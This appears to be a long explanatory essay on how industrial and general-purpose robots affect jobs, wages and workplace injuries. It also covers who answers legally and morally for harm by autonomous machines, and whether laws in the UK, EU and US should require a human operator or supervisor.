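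Most jobs include several tasks, so delegating one rarely removes the whole job at once. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that apparently autonomous systems still need people to install, clean, repair and remotely supervise them, and to label data. But the people who lose work may not be the ones who get these jobs, as when a taxi driver in Phoenix loses work to a driverless car whose remote assistant is in the Philippines.

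### What industrial robots did to employment

The best-known American study, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are roughly metropolitan areas, between 1990 and 2007. Places with many car factories were more exposed to robots than places with few, so the economists could check whether employment and wages grew more slowly in the more exposed places.

According to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, each additional robot replaced about 6.6 jobs in its own area. The national figure was lower, at 3.3, because cheaper goods helped people in other places and industries. MIT Sloan reports that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, a total of about 400,000 lost jobs.

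The most exposed areas were not on a different trend before 1990, and Acemoglu and Restrepo could separate the effect of robots from the effects of offshoring and of imports from China and Mexico. The local result is more certain than the national one, because comparing areas doesn't directly show what happened to the whole country. Carmakers owned 38 per cent of the robots, which makes it harder to rule out other problems in car-making towns as an explanation.

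Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same approach to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Nobody had counted the robots in each place, so they predicted the increase from local industries:

$$\text{exposure}_r = \sum_j \frac{E_{jr}}{E_r} \times \frac{\Delta R_j}{E_j}.$$

The first fraction is the share of area $r$'s workers employed in industry $j$. The second is the number of robots industry $j$ added nationally per worker. If a fifth of a town's workers make cars, and the car industry added 100 robots per 1,000 workers, the industry adds 20 robots per 1,000 workers to the town's predicted exposure.

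A boom in German car sales could make factories buy robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide any jobs lost to the robots. To avoid this problem, Dauth and colleagues used robot adoption in seven other European countries to predict adoption in Germany. They estimated that each robot meant 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs but about two more jobs in the rest of the local economy. Neither figure is statistically significant under the more cautious of their two measures of uncertainty. Their finding that total employment barely changed is more precise.

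The losses fell mostly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started work in services instead. Workers who already had factory jobs tended to stay with their employer and move into new tasks, often better-paid ones. Those who had to leave their employer lost earnings and didn't easily recover them. More young people also chose university over vocational training, so the long-term effect on their generation may not be bad.

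In Japan, robots seem to have created jobs. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) compares industries whose robot prices fell by different amounts between 1978 and 2017. Makers of transport machinery benefited from a large fall in the price of welding robots, while electronics makers gained less because assembly robots fell less in price. When an industry's robot prices fell by 1 per cent, it used 1.54 per cent more robots and employed 0.44 per cent more people, because lower costs allowed it to expand.

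| Country | Change in employment for one more robot per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|
| United States | −1.6% |
| Germany | +0.07% (95% confidence interval −0.28 to +0.42) |
| Japan | +2.2% |

The American figure is the one Adachi and colleagues give for comparison with their own. The three studies differ in method and period, so the countries may differ less than the table suggests. But the model is consistent with all three results, since the outcome depends on how much production grows when costs fall. If Japanese companies won some of their extra sales from foreign competitors, part of Japan's gain was a loss for other countries.

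The same problem affects studies of single companies. ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank, argues that automation is not a general threat to workers, and cites a finding that Spanish manufacturers employed 10 per cent more people within four years of adopting robots. But the published version of that study, *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021), found that the firms that adopted robots were already performing better than others. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* notes that such firms often grow at the expense of competitors without robots. If one company grows from 100 workers to 110 while its rival shrinks from 100 to 85, a study of the first company alone would show a gain, although the two companies together have lost five jobs.

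### Why general-purpose robots may have different effects

The robots in these studies mostly worked in factories, which employed a minority of workers. In Germany, the largest job gains came in services to other businesses, including computing, cleaning and security. Robots that could clean offices and patrol buildings might replace people in some of the jobs that made up for the losses in manufacturing. The German result might therefore not be repeated, even with the same unions and universities.

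General-purpose robots could also be better for workers than older robots if they cut costs much further and so increased production more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* warns against applying the old estimates mechanically to other countries or to humanoids, a caution that applies to both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

Economists have begun to measure which jobs robots with modern AI might affect. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) measures this exposure for occupations, industries and places, because these robots might be able to work across many tasks and environments. It also describes a parallel study by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, who rate whether robots demonstrated today can do each physical task in O*NET, an American database of occupations, and combine the ratings into a score for each job.

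A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but not that it can do it 480 times a shift without help. Exposure scores also don't predict how many jobs will be lost. If robots can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks, the job might disappear, or it might become a better-paid one built around the remaining task.

Too few humanoids are at work so far to measure their effect directly. About 7,500 went into real-world work in the first half of 2026. If each displaced 3.3 people, as the average American industrial robot did, they would displace about 25,000 people worldwide. Cost is still a barrier. Sellers reports that Agility Robotics charges about $500,000 for a trial of its humanoid, enough to pay for 11 warehouse workers for a year at $45,000 each. Tesla doesn't expect to start selling its Optimus humanoid to other companies until around the end of 2027.

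### Warehouses, roads, docks and car plants

A company can reduce the number of people it needs without dismissing anyone. In October 2025, the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. According to the documents, Amazon could avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033 while selling about twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view.

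If Amazon's plan works, the people who lose out may never know it, because the jobs they would have applied for won't exist. Many warehouse workers leave each year anyway, so employment can fall quickly without layoffs. Layoff figures would therefore understate the effect of automation at Amazon, much as secure jobs for older German workers hid the shortage of openings for younger ones.

Driverless taxis already do the work of thousands of drivers. Waymo's cars gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. A driver working 160 hours a month at two rides an hour would give 320 rides, so Waymo's cars did the work of roughly 4,800 full-time drivers. The number of lost jobs is probably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, caught a bus or stayed at home.

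Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so competition from driverless cars is more likely to leave them waiting longer between fares than to get them dismissed. Suppose a driver earns $30 an hour in fares and pays $10 an hour for the car, with or without a passenger. If driverless taxis take a tenth of the driver's fares, hourly fares fall to $27 and income after costs falls from $20 to $17, a drop of 15 per cent. A proper test of the effect on earnings would compare drivers in cities with and without driverless taxis, before and after the service began.

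The effect on lorry drivers depends largely on which parts of the job companies delegate to AI. Besides driving on motorways, drivers secure loads, check tyres and reverse into crowded yards. If companies delegate only the motorway driving, some drivers could work locally and sleep at home. But many American lorry drivers are paid by the mile, so losing long, easy motorway stretches could reduce their pay more than losing the same number of hours in a loading yard.

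Dockworkers have more power to bargain over automation because a small number of them can close a port. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days at ports on the American East and Gulf coasts. Their six-year contract raised wages by 62 per cent and kept a ban on full automation. Employers can still add partly automated equipment if they protect jobs. The contract preserves work for current members but only postpones the dispute until the end of the decade.

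Hyundai's South Korean union took a similar position in January 2026, saying it wouldn't allow a single humanoid onto production lines without an agreement. Hyundai had just announced plans to use the Atlas humanoid, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. The union doesn't represent the workers there, so Hyundai can gain experience with the robots before it has to reach a deal in Korea.

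Dauth and colleagues found that robots displaced manufacturing workers mainly where unions were weak. This suggests bargaining can affect whether robots displace workers, although strong unions may differ from weak ones in other ways, such as the kinds of factories they represent. Protecting existing workers may also leave fewer openings for new ones.

### Do robots fill jobs that nobody wants?

Employers often say they need robots because they can't find enough workers. Perlo and colleagues similarly suggest that future machines could do farm and factory jobs as working-age populations decline. A robot doesn't displace anyone if the job it does would otherwise stay unfilled.

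But an employer may have vacancies simply because the pay is too low for the hours and conditions. In a genuine shortage, employers compete for workers, so pay should rise faster than in similar jobs. American haulage companies have complained of a driver shortage for decades, but Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found in a 2019 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that the market for drivers worked much like others, with higher pay attracting more people. Driverless lorries would let the companies avoid raising pay, so drivers could miss out on a rise even if no company dismissed one of them.

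There is a stronger case that Japanese nursing homes, which serve an ageing population, are really short of workers. Regional governments subsidised robots by different amounts, so researchers could separate the effect of the robots from other differences between homes. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports that homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses. The whole increase was in "non-regular" staff, which covers part-time and temporary workers, and the number of non-regular care workers doubled.

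That result supports employers who say robots can help them run a short-staffed service, but raises a question about the quality of the new jobs. The robots mainly help staff lift and monitor residents, so the study is evidence about assistive tools. A machine that could wash and dress someone by itself might reduce staffing.

### Safer warehouses with more injuries

Robots can take over work that kills or injures people. A driverless lorry has nobody in the cab to be crushed in a crash, and a robot that lifts heavy boxes can spare workers from back injuries. The workers who remain may still get hurt, particularly if they have to keep up with the machines.

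Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied robots and injuries at Amazon's warehouses. Their data covered more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Warehouses with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, which caused people to miss work, but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, which often led to lighter duties.

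Warehouse robots took over much of the walking and heavy lifting, which left people with more repetitive work at a faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that non-severe injuries rose most at busy times such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. It also draws on thousands of online posts by workers. Those in robotic warehouses found the job less exhausting, but some described targets two to three times as high as elsewhere, and some said the monotony made them "zone out".

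The total number of injuries could rise or fall, depending on how common severe and non-severe injuries were initially. Suppose 100 workers have five severe and three non-severe injuries a year. After the changes Burtch and colleagues found, they would have three severe and about 5.3 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 8 to about 8.3. Most people would probably prefer the second set, but "non-severe" is a poor guide to lifelong harm, because a strained shoulder that never heals can matter more than a broken finger that does.

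If each worker also handled twice as many items, injuries per item would fall by nearly half. A company could then truthfully claim that robots had made each delivery safer, even though each worker was about as likely to get hurt as before.

Other figures seem to conflict with this study. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) covers an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which analysed records from more than 150 warehouses. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 per cent higher than at other sites. Amazon says injury rates in its own data for 2022 were lower at sites with robots.

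The sources disagree partly because they define serious injuries differently. The union coalition counts an injury as serious if it leads to lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues classify many of those injuries as non-severe. Amazon also disputed Reveal's definition. Simple comparisons between sites can also mislead, since robotic warehouses may be newer or busier. The later Amazon figures could reflect real improvements, but they come from the company and cover a different year.

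Fully delegating a physical task to AI would end the repetitive strain it causes workers. Until then, partial automation may leave workers with only the few movements that robots can't make, and repeating those movements all day causes strain.

### Wages if machines can do nearly all physical work

In the task model, almost complete automation need not mean low wages. If workers' share of the value produced fell from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, average wages would still rise as long as the value produced per worker grew more than tenfold. If output doubled four times, as in a modest industrial explosion, and the number of workers stayed the same, average wages would be 60 per cent higher. This would require people to keep doing something valuable that machines couldn't replace.

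Adachi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which technological progress benefits at least some workers under fairly general assumptions. Those workers could be nurses, engineers and musicians, while people who lift and carry for a living become poorer. Manual workers could retrain for office work, but *How exposed is work to robotics?* notes that language models mostly affect cognitive and often better-paid jobs. If AI advances in both physical and cognitive work, each group will have fewer jobs to move into.

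The pessimistic case is clearest when a robot can do everything a manual worker can. The average humanoid sold for about $29,600 in the first half of 2026. At that price, one that worked 20 hours a day for three years would cost about $1.35 an hour, plus electricity, repairs and any human help. No current humanoid can do this in most jobs. But if one could, people would find it hard to earn much more than the robot's hourly cost for work where customers didn't care who did it.

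Low pay would buy more if robots also made food, clothes and furniture cheaper. But robots couldn't create more land in city centres, so workers might still be unable to afford rent there. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled a scenario in which wages rise for a while as automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse when machines can do those tasks too. Rising wages early on would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

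Customers may still want people for some physical work, such as comforting a patient or cooking in a restaurant where they can watch the chef. These jobs could pay well in a rich society if enough customers had money to spend and the workers who lost other jobs didn't all compete for them.

### What governments and employers could do

Some proposed remedies don't require predicting how good robots will become. George Mason University's account of the warehouse study recommends rotating workers between tasks and setting realistic targets. OnLabor cites Thomas Kochan, an industrial relations professor at MIT, who argues that companies should design jobs and technology together, with workers involved from the start. Inspectors could also track injuries that lead to lighter duties, so that a fall in lost workdays doesn't hide a rise in strained wrists.

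Retraining seems most promising when workers can stay with their employer. In Germany, people who moved to new tasks in the same plant did better than those who had to leave. A government could subsidise such moves, although it would also have to help young people who were never hired there. If cleaning and driving jobs were disappearing as well, retraining might prepare people for work that would soon be gone too.

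A tax on robots could slow automation and pay for support, but it would also discourage the machines that save the most labour and lower prices. Robots are also hard to define for tax purposes. In the statistics that Dauth and colleagues used, a reprogrammable arm counts as a robot and a conveyor belt doesn't. A tax based on that definition might lead a factory to buy a less flexible machine that displaces just as many people.

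If workers' share of income became very small, governments could tax profits or land and pay everyone an income, or give citizens shares in the companies that own the machines. Shares would give people a claim on what robots produce, whereas a future government could cut the income payments. Neither arrangement would restore the influence people lose when nobody needs their labour.

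## Who answers for harm, and should the law require a human?

When a machine run entirely by AI hurts someone, the law can make a company or an insurer pay even if nobody was careless. Deciding who, if anyone, deserves the blame is harder. Some people want the law to require a human operator, partly so that somebody is always responsible. But an operator who can't realistically prevent an accident adds little safety and may take blame that belongs to the company.

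### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is fairly responsible. He started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and could choose to act differently. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

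A learning machine fits neither case. In one of Matthias's examples, a Mars rover learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't send it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on images it gathered after landing. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child. Matthias adds that a machine must make errors to learn by trial and error, so its maker can't promise to remove them all.

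The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while they work. Waymo, by contrast, tests a version of its software and then installs it on every car. Its engineers couldn't have known that a car would pass a particular school bus, but they knew that any release might contain a serious mistake. The company also chose how many cars received the release and how soon. That seems like enough control to make the company partly responsible. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers.

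He rejects statistics as an answer because a good average doesn't rule out errors. But people are often responsible for risks even when they couldn't predict the exact result. For example, a drunk driver is responsible even though he doesn't know whom he will hit.

### Paying without fault

Matthias discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, but separating them removes much of the practical problem. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they took all reasonable care.

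This also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that nobody could prove were their fault. Suppose fitting a $300 sensor to each of 10,000 robots would prevent one $1 million injury a year. That saves $100 per robot each year, so a company that pays for every injury recovers the cost in three years. If victims had to prove carelessness, the company might save money by leaving the sensor out and arguing that none of its competitors fits one.

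Strict liability works only if the company can pay. A start-up with $5 million couldn't properly compensate 300 people seriously injured by one bad update, so the law usually needs to require insurance too. Insurers find this risk hard to price. More than 90 per cent of the Waymo miles in Jang's insurance data came from just three urban areas. With a common set of starting assumptions, the model's forecasts for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, and Jang had to choose narrower assumptions to get usable figures. Insurers would have even less data on a company putting its first humanoids into homes.

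Nor does compensation settle who was to blame. A family may receive a payment without ever learning whether engineers ignored a warning.

### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, by taking the blame.

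One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and operators made things worse by shutting off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe. Early newspaper reports mainly blamed human error.

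Rules can build in the same bias. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned under that standard.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while indicating to technicians that it hadn't delivered the dose. The technicians had almost no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the news came out only after months of inquiries, so newspapers blamed the computer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to act. The Tempe crash fits this pattern, since the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The operator in that crash did bear some responsibility,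 however.

Elish's article relies on a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens, and it is about public blame, not legal liability. But the idea applies well to remote assistants. When an assistant wrongly told a Waymo that there was no school bus with active signals, "human error" was an accurate but incomplete description, because Waymo had designed the question and the system for answering it.

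Other drivers can take the blame too. When people kept hitting Google's early test cars from behind, reports blamed the human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have contributed by driving more cautiously than other drivers expected.

### Who has to prove what

Some laws require a company to show that a machine is safe before using it, while others leave it to someone else to show afterwards that it was dangerous.

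| Where and what | Before use | After harm or a violation |
|---|---|---|
| UK, driverless vehicles (not yet fully in force) | Company must satisfy the government that the vehicle can drive safely and legally | Victim shows that the vehicle caused the damage while driving itself; government can suspend it after one traffic offence |
| EU, robots and other machinery | Manufacturer must show that the machine meets safety requirements | Victim shows a defect, damage and a causal link, with help from the court in complex cases |
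| US, federal vehicle rules | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | NHTSA must show a safety defect to force a recall |
| California, driverless vehicles | Company must qualify for a permit | State can restrict or suspend the permit; police can cite the company |

### Britain moves responsibility to a company

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". This is close to full delegation. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass.

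The government must also write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's comparisons with average drivers wouldn't be enough to show that its cars meet this higher standard.

Some authorised cars will still carry a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, with some exceptions. This immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed could still be an offence.

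The Act also makes it harder for a company to shift responsibility back to the user with a sudden alert. If a car can tell the user to take over, the government must require it, as far as practicable, to give enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime, and stay safe if the user never responds. That largely answers Elish's objection to the autopilot rule, because a person's failure to take over doesn't excuse the machine.

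For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act allows the government to license operators, who would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on the way. The government can also require a company to take reasonable steps to bring in a worker for questioning, even one with no other connection to the UK, such as a remote assistant in the Philippines.

Compensation falls under a separate law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. The insurer pays for damage that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was faulty. The insurer can then reclaim the money from whoever was at fault, including under product liability law, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018). A victim who was partly to blame may receive less. With limited exceptions,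 the Act also stops insurers from excluding this liability from their policies.

Much of the 2024 scheme isn't operating yet. The government can't authorise any vehicle under it until Parliament approves the safety principles, and consultation on a draft ran until September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. A permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses came into force in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

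From January 2027, companies also may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. This should make it harder for companies to sell a car by suggesting that it drives itself and then blame the driver for not watching the road.

None of this covers a robot in a warehouse or a home. Perlo and colleagues consider the authorised company a useful model for other machines, but point out that the law for cars could build on existing rules. A home-care robot has no equivalent of a driver whose legal duties a company can take over.

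### Europe's rules for robots and defective products

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sets broader rules for robots. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" but not driverless cars or aerial drones. Manufacturers must show that their machines meet its safety requirements before selling them, and an outside body must check certain higher-risk kinds. According to Perlo and colleagues, a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and manufacturers must keep data on its safety-related decisions available for a year.

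The regulation also requires that people can correct a machine "at all times" to keep it safe. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means intervening while the machine is moving or sending it a software update later. If it means intervening in real time, the rule comes close to requiring a human monitor.

They also describe the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as contradictory because it sets a six-month minimum for keeping similar records, but a manufacturer that keeps them for a year would satisfy both laws. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products, so regulation of these products depends more on the machinery rules for now.

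The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers harm caused by products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. This could be very difficult when the evidence is inside a neural network, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

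One of the directive's defences leaves a form of Matthias's gap. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. A manufacturer might use it when the defect comes from something a robot learned after it was sold. The defence is weaker if the manufacturer still controls the robot's software, because it then has to keep up with new knowledge.

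National laws still matter a great deal for cars. Germany makes the "keeper" of a level 4 car, who is roughly its owner, liable for injuries even when the keeper is not at fault. Perlo and colleagues object that this overlooks the manufacturer, the operator and whoever updates the software. The objection is less serious if the keeper's insurer can later recover money from those parties. An injured person also benefits from having one obvious party to claim from.

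### America relies more on correction afterwards

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before companies use it. To force a recall, the agency has to show a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. Companies usually file recalls themselves, as Waymo did over the school buses. Its cars kept passing buses after that recall, so a company can meet its duty to file without solving the problem. Injured people generally sue under state law, arguing that a company was careless or its product was defective.

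California requires a company to get a state permit before running cars without a driver. The state can restrict the permit without waiting for a crash, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. Police can now cite the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

Some federal proposals would mainly make companies disclose more. Under the proposed AV STEP programme, approved manufacturers would have to share details of the simulations they train on, the conditions their vehicles are meant for, and how they oversee the vehicles. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he was preparing a bill on remote assistance. The bill would set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the signal delay, and would require companies to report on their operations. Reporting is probably the best place to start, because without better data lawmakers can't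 tell whether the other rules would prevent mistakes.

A warehouse robot doesn't need such a permit. If it injures an employee, workers' compensation usually pays without proof of fault, but in return the employee generally can't sue the employer. The manufacturer is then the main target for a lawsuit. After a transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams at the Ford plant, a jury awarded his family $10 million in a suit against the vehicle's manufacturer.

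### The case for a compulsory human

Adewumi and colleagues want responsible human oversight of autonomous AI, and they reject any expiry date for that requirement. They leave it to developers and others to decide what oversight should involve in each field, so their position doesn't necessarily require a person in every vehicle.

Some of Adewumi and colleagues' arguments apply well to physical machines. Attackers can corrupt a neural network with a few manipulated training examples, sometimes fewer than 50, without reducing its overall performance. A person might notice strange behavior that a robot's software doesn't detect. Adewumi and colleagues also argue that keeping people involved gives workers a chance to learn new skills, and they call this humane even where full automation would be profitable.

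Other parts of their case are weaker. They cite AI incidents reported in the media, which rose from below 100 to more than 600 shortly after ChatGPT launched. That rise partly reflects greater use of AI and more interest from journalists, and it is poor evidence about robots. They also worry that people trust AI blindly, which is a good reason to want oversight, but the overseer may trust the machine blindly too.

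The Teamsters union, which represents many American lorry drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in driverless vehicles weighing at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. An operator in the cab could secure a shifting load or deal with a burst tyre, which driving software can't do. The requirement would also protect the operator's job, which is a legitimate aim but needs a justification other than safety.

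### The case against

The main safety objection to requiring a human supervisor is that people are poor at watching machines that seldom fail. Matthias adds that supervision becomes impossible when a machine has better information than its supervisor or acts too fast to follow. He also points out that people often build such machines because no expert is available. For example, a cancer-detection system for remote villages would have little purpose if every village needed a specialist to check it.

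Requiring a human could also lead to more deaths by slowing the spread of safer machines. According to Waymo's figures, its cars avoided roughly one crash involving serious injury or death for every five million miles. At four million miles a week, replacing them with average drivers for a year would mean about 40 more such crashes.

Putting an operator in each of Waymo's 3,000 cars around the clock would take about 12,600 people working 40 hours a week, compared with about 290 for its remote assistance. Waymo would probably leave many of the cars parked instead.

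This calculation depends on Waymo's good record. For a new company's cars or a humanoid robot in a kitchen, nobody knows whether delaying their use would save lives or lead to more deaths. While such machines are unproven, it makes sense to require a human supervisor as well as automatic safeguards, and to drop the supervisor requirement when the evidence is good enough.

The EU already requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight, even when the drone navigates by itself, according to Perlo and colleagues. A pilot who checks the route and makes sure nobody is underneath can control much of the risk, but one who only presses "start" could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

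### Driving, surgery, demolition and care

Whether requiring a human improves safety depends largely on whether that person has time to change the outcome, which varies within a single job.

| Task | When a person can change the outcome | When a person is often too late |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | A car has stopped safely and needs advice | A pedestrian steps into the road |
| Surgery | Before the robot removes an organ | A blood vessel tears suddenly |
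| Demolition | Before the machine brings down a wall | The wall has started to fall |
| Care | Before the robot changes someone's routine or treatment | A frail person slips while the robot is lifting her |

The case for requiring a person to monitor a self-driving car at all times is weak once the car has a strong safety record. Requiring a company to answer for the car and provide remote help draws on more of what people do well than constant monitoring does. The case for a human on board is stronger for heavy lorries, because their drivers do other work besides driving, but that person doesn't have to watch the road for hours.

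The case for requiring a human is much stronger in surgery. Perlo and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. A surgeon could prevent this by confirming the organ before the robot cuts. A robot also can't stop halfway and leave the patient open. Until it can handle serious complications alone, a surgeon has to be ready to finish the operation, and needs enough regular practice to do it well.

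A demolition machine on a fenced, empty site doesn't need constant watching. But knocking down a wall is irreversible and seldom urgent, so little is lost by waiting for an engineer to confirm that the building is empty and that the remaining structure will stand. A rule could require this approval before each wall comes down without requiring anyone to sit beside the machine all day.

Someone supervising a care robot through a screen can't catch a resident who slips, so the robot needs built-in limits on speed and force. People are more useful for making decisions about how residents live and for noticing mistreatment that a resident with dementia can't report. EU data protection law already gives people some right to human intervention when an automated decision significantly affects them, but Perlo and colleagues think it is unclear how that could work during an immediate physical encounter.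 A resident can ask a nurse to review her care plan, but she can't ask for a review of the robot's grip while it is lifting her. Regular visits from a person with the authority to take the robot out of use would probably protect her better than someone monitoring 40 bedrooms remotely.
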